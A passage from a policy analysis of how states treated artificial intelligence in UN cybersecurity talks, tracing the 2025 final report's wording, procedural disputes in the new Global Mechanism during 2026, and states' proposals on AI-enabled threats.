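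The count of speakers covers the whole debate on threats, so it can't show who talked most about AI. Russia spoke 44 times, Iran 26, the European Union 23 and China 22. Among the states that raised AI early, Germany spoke 20 times, El Salvador 15, Mauritius 10 and Kenya 9. UNIDIR notes in its concluding chapter that its similar count of states per session leaves out those that only aligned themselves with a group's statement.

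The concluding chapter identifies capacity-building, the role of non-state participants and critical infrastructure as topics that recurred across at least three agenda items. AI is not among these, nor among the other topics the chapter mentions as having been considered. This is consistent with the adopted reports, in which AI appears only under threats.

The chapter on threats also gives two accounts of how states' descriptions of AI changed. In the first, states began the last cycle treating AI and quantum computing mainly as "threat multipliers", which make existing dangers worse, and ended it treating them as neutral technologies with good and bad uses. In the second, "threat multiplier" became the more common description as discussions matured.

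The footnotes do not show a clear shift in either direction. Five of the seven speeches cited for neutrality and six of the seven cited for the multiplier view come from the same two sessions, in December 2024 and February 2025. Persi Paoli and colleagues cite South Korea and Pakistan for both views at the same meetings. Italy is cited for neutrality in December and for the multiplier view in February, the reverse of the described shift from the multiplier view to neutrality. The African Group called AI a multiplier in July 2025, when that shift should have been complete.

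The adopted texts don't support a simple shift either. In 2024, states paired the neutrality principle with a forecast of worse attacks, and in 2025 with the point about lower barriers to entry, which also multiply a threat. The two descriptions are compatible, since a technology can be neutral in itself and still make attackers more dangerous. The paper compares the final report with the 2023 report but passes over the 2024 text, in which states had already combined the two descriptions.

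## What was left to the Global Mechanism and what it did in 2026

### What the final report handed over

States gave the Global Mechanism no task specific to AI. In paragraph 30, the only recommendation in the final report's threats section, they agreed to keep using the Mechanism to discuss existing and potential threats and possible cooperative measures. This recommendation covers ransomware and undersea cables as much as AI. Other recommendations in the report are more definite. For example, states are to set up an online portal for capacity-building and keep updating the voluntary checklist on the 11 norms until they can finalise it.

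In paragraph 36 of the section on norms, states reaffirmed that they could develop additional norms over time, which could include one on AI, and proposed that the Global Mechanism could continue that discussion. States may find it easier to add practical advice on AI to the checklist under an existing norm, such as the one on supply chains, because they would not have to agree that AI needs a norm of its own.

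### How an AI proposal could become a recommendation

Under Annex I of the final report, the Global Mechanism meets for two weeks a year. One week is a formal plenary, organised by the five parts of the framework: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building. The other week is for two dedicated thematic groups, one on specific ICT security challenges ("the challenges group" below) and one on capacity-building. According to *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*, by the European think tank interface, this pattern runs for four years, and a review conference follows in the fifth.

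Suppose a state wants agreed guidance on sharing information about AI-enabled attacks. It could propose this directly in the plenary, but states created the thematic groups for detailed work of this kind. The route through the challenges group has four stages:

1. The state gets AI onto the group's rotating agenda. Annex I does not specify who chooses the topics.
2. Experts brief the group. They come from a pool that states nominate, and the Chair prepares guiding questions for the discussion.
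3. The group's facilitators, who run its meetings, consult states and may send draft recommendations to the plenary. They do not have to send any.
4. The plenary considers the draft and decides by consensus, so a single state can stop it.

States could instead ask for an additional thematic group on AI, which Annex I allows for a fixed period. But creating one also requires consensus, so a state that would block the guidance could block the group too. The review conference will decide how many thematic groups the next cycle should have and what they should cover, which gives supporters of an AI group another chance several years later.

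### Disputes over procedure in the first year

The UN General Assembly endorsed the final report on 1 December 2025 in resolution 80/16, *Open-ended working group* (2025), and asked the Secretary-General to support the start of the Global Mechanism in 2026. The resolution does not mention AI.

At the organisational session of 30–31 March 2026, states elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, as Chair for 2026–2027. Russia questioned the process leading up to the election but did not block it, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. The first plenary ran from 20 to 24 July. On its opening day, states adopted an agenda for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries without objection, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary the institute prepared with AI tools and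 then checked.

The choice of facilitators was more contentious. López named Australia and Egypt for the challenges group, and Malaysia and the Netherlands for the capacity-building group. Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those who argued that all member states should have made the choice. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of the afternoon of 20 July, records China's objection that no one had appointed facilitators without consensus since the subject reached the UN in 1998. Belarus said that a whole group of states had distanced itself from the procedure, but López kept the facilitators she had named.

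China also objected to letting the Chair choose topics by judging which had the most support, because this would turn consensus into a kind of vote. It wanted states either to agree on the topics by consensus or to let each country raise whatever it considered important. The first option would let a single state keep AI off the agenda, while the second would allow AI onto it but might leave very little time to discuss it. Kiribati and New Zealand preferred a short list for this reason, and a long one would be hardest on small delegations.

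States also disagreed about what a thematic group should send to the plenary. Brazil wanted a clear procedure for passing on negotiated recommendations. Germany accepted written recommendations if states had agreed on them between meetings. The Netherlands preferred an oral report, since negotiating text would take time from the discussion and burden small delegations. With only an oral report, a facilitator would mention an AI proposal in a speech to the plenary, and a state would still have to turn it into text there.

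Access to outside experts is also a difficulty, which matters for AI because private companies develop the leading models. As in the working group, any state can object to the accreditation of a company or civil society group. The Chair can then consult for up to three months, but states need consensus to override the objection. Estonia, with EU support, objected to the company Positive Technologies, which the EU accused of supporting Russian cyber operations. Russia objected to four organisations whose contributions Italy then used in its own statement.

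Groups can also put their views to the Chair informally, as the Association for Progressive Communications did at an online dialogue with López on 17 July (APC, 2026). UNIDIR lists accreditation among the matters states have yet to settle. Its summary of the July discussion of AI contains no agreed measure from either a state or an outside group.

### What states asked for in July 2026

AI had already come up in March. In the United Nations' *First Organizational Session of the new Global Mechanism*, another automatic transcript, Chile said analysing emerging challenges, including AI and automated cyber operations, should be central to the new body's work. Pakistan wanted progress on emerging technologies and left open whether that meant new norms, a binding treaty or both. Japan wanted the challenges group to prioritise ransomware and attacks on critical infrastructure.

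By July, AI was hard to avoid. In the United Nations transcript, 22 of the 28 statements on threats during the first afternoon mention it. Much of what delegations said was familiar from the working group, such as the warnings about deepfakes and lower barriers to entry. Their requests were newer, and Türkiye's were the most detailed. It suggested that emerging technologies, including advanced AI models, might become a standing item in the threats discussion, and proposed that states consider:

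- shared assessments of the risks from AI-enabled threats;
- voluntary norms and safeguards for developing and deploying high-capacity models;
- responsible access to the most sensitive capabilities;
- structured sharing of information about AI-enabled incidents;
- closer alignment with international work on AI governance.

China went further in one respect, calling on states to consider global standards and a system for testing the risks of large AI models, according to a United Nations transcript of the same title (2026) for the morning of 21 July. It criticised leaving the matter to private companies or small circles of countries, and said that addressing such threats in the Global Mechanism, including its thematic groups, was a responsibility. In 2023 China had argued that AI was outside the working group's mandate, but it now wanted the successor body to take on a larger AI question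 than did most of the states it had opposed then.

Other delegations mainly wanted time for discussion. South Africa asked for AI-driven threats to be among the challenges group's priorities in December, and Italy suggested the link between AI and cybersecurity as a topic. The Pacific Islands Forum proposed practical products such as plain threat briefings and best-practice guidance. Singapore wanted the challenges group to consider AI as a threat, a tool and a target, and the capacity-building group to work out what help states would need. Mexico and Colombia also stressed attacks on AI systems.

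Algeria and France were worried about unequal access to advanced AI. Algeria warned that the digital divide could become a "security divide" if only a few actors had advanced AI-enabled capabilities. France described a similar gap between those who can use and independently assess the most advanced models and those who cannot. Botswana brought back the issue of bias in AI systems, which it said could automate discrimination. States had left this issue out of all four OEWG reports.

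Some delegations in these two transcripts objected to particular ways of dealing with AI, but none seems to have repeated the 2023 argument that AI as a whole was outside the mandate. Switzerland saw no need for new voluntary norms or confidence-building measures on AI, because the existing ones are not tied to any technology. New Zealand and Israel warned against duplicating other UN work on AI. Estonia said that the Global Mechanism should address AI's effects on cyber threats but was not the place to negotiate rules on AI governance.

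Iran's position could also delay work on AI. Iran wanted states to deal with the threats they had already identified before expanding into new areas, and to use the Chair's summary from the first OEWG as a basis. That summary contains the passage on machine learning that states had kept out of the 2021 consensus report, so Iran's approach would not exclude AI entirely. The United States did not mention AI in its statement on threats. It opposed new binding agreements and told states to build on existing consensus instead of "searching for gaps that do not exist".

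Russia mostly discussed AI in connection with technology companies that work for armed forces and intelligence agencies, and it proposed this "militarization of the private sector" as a topic for the challenges group. China made a similar complaint about a country it did not name. Western delegations were more concerned with criminals and hostile states misusing AI models. A discussion of AI could therefore become an argument about which governments and companies are to blame.

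Some of Türkiye's proposals are more likely to succeed than others. Shared risk assessments and incident information fit easily within what Estonia and New Zealand want the Global Mechanism to do. Norms for developing models, or rules on who may use them, come much closer to AI governance. The existing norms cover AI-enabled attacks but offer less guidance on whether a company should release a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. This seems to be the main gap Türkiye was trying to fill.

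### The return of the threat repository

The working group discussed Kenya's proposed repository of cyber threats but never included it in an adopted report. The idea came up again on 20 July 2026, when Brazil supported discussing "the creation of a threat repository", together with common terminology and the sharing of good practices. Brazil did not mention Kenya or propose a design.

Other states asked for some of the things a repository could provide. Iraq wanted developing countries to receive threat information and the related technical indicators, which are traces that help defenders recognise an attack. Indonesia called for shared early warning and structured exchanges on incident trends, and Nauru wanted shared assessments in plain terms. Türkiye's proposal on AI-enabled incidents could perhaps form part of such a repository. These proposals do not remove the earlier fear of politicisation,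 which probably became harder to dismiss after several states accused each other of cyberattacks in the July debate.

### How the 2025 wording compares with later events

South Korea told the July plenary that advanced AI models had further transformed the threat landscape since states adopted the final report. Canada referred to a joint statement by its own cybersecurity agency and those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand on the risks of these models. It said that the models had shown unprecedented abilities to find software flaws on their own, produce ways to exploit them and coordinate multi-stage attacks. The table compares the text of the final report with the main developments that states described.

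| Development described in July 2026 | Coverage in the 2025 final report |
|---|---|
| AI-generated malware and deepfakes | Named in paragraph 26 |
| AI agents or autonomous tools used in attacks | Not named; partly covered by the sentence on lower barriers to entry |
| AI that discovers software flaws | Not named; paragraphs 23 and 25 cover the exploitation and sale of flaws in general |
| Attacks on AI systems and training data | Paragraph 26 calls for the safety and security of both |
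| Software maintainers who cannot fix flaws quickly enough | Not mentioned |
| Unequal access to the most capable models | Not mentioned; paragraph 28 refers to the digital divide in general |

The omission of AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps with little human direction, is partly a matter of wording. States wrote that AI models had lowered barriers to entry "including through" malware and deepfakes, which leaves room for other examples. The sentence covers an amateur who uses an agent to break into a network, but not a skilled military unit that uses agents to attack many more networks, because the unit never faced such a barrier. The Netherlands said that the growing use of agentic AI was accelerating threats, and Switzerland spoke of operations that might even be autonomous.

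In July 2026, Estonia, Singapore, Sweden and the United Kingdom all described AI's effects in terms of speed or scale. The 2024 report covers these effects better than the final report does.

Automated discovery of flaws is a more serious omission because it affects both attackers and defenders. Italy said that AI was finding flaws and producing ways to exploit them too quickly for traditional defences. Switzerland and Germany described the strain on the people, often volunteers, who maintain open-source software. Under one of the 11 existing norms, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities. But reporting a flaw helps only if someone has time to fix it, and the final report contains no measure for maintainers who receive more reports than they can handle.

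### The December meetings

UNODA lists the thematic groups' first meetings for 7–11 December 2026. After the July plenary, López circulated a proposal on topics, set up the pool of experts and issued guiding questions. According to UNIDIR, the challenges group's topic is emerging ICT threats and the impact of technological developments on critical infrastructure. The capacity-building group will consider the basic capacities that states need to protect such infrastructure and to implement the framework.

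Neither topic names AI, but it would be hard to discuss technological developments without it. The focus on critical infrastructure clearly covers a model that finds flaws in power grid software, but it may not cover a deepfake in an election campaign. As of 5 December the groups had not met, so they had made no recommendation on AI. Any draft they produce could reach a plenary in 2027 at the earliest.
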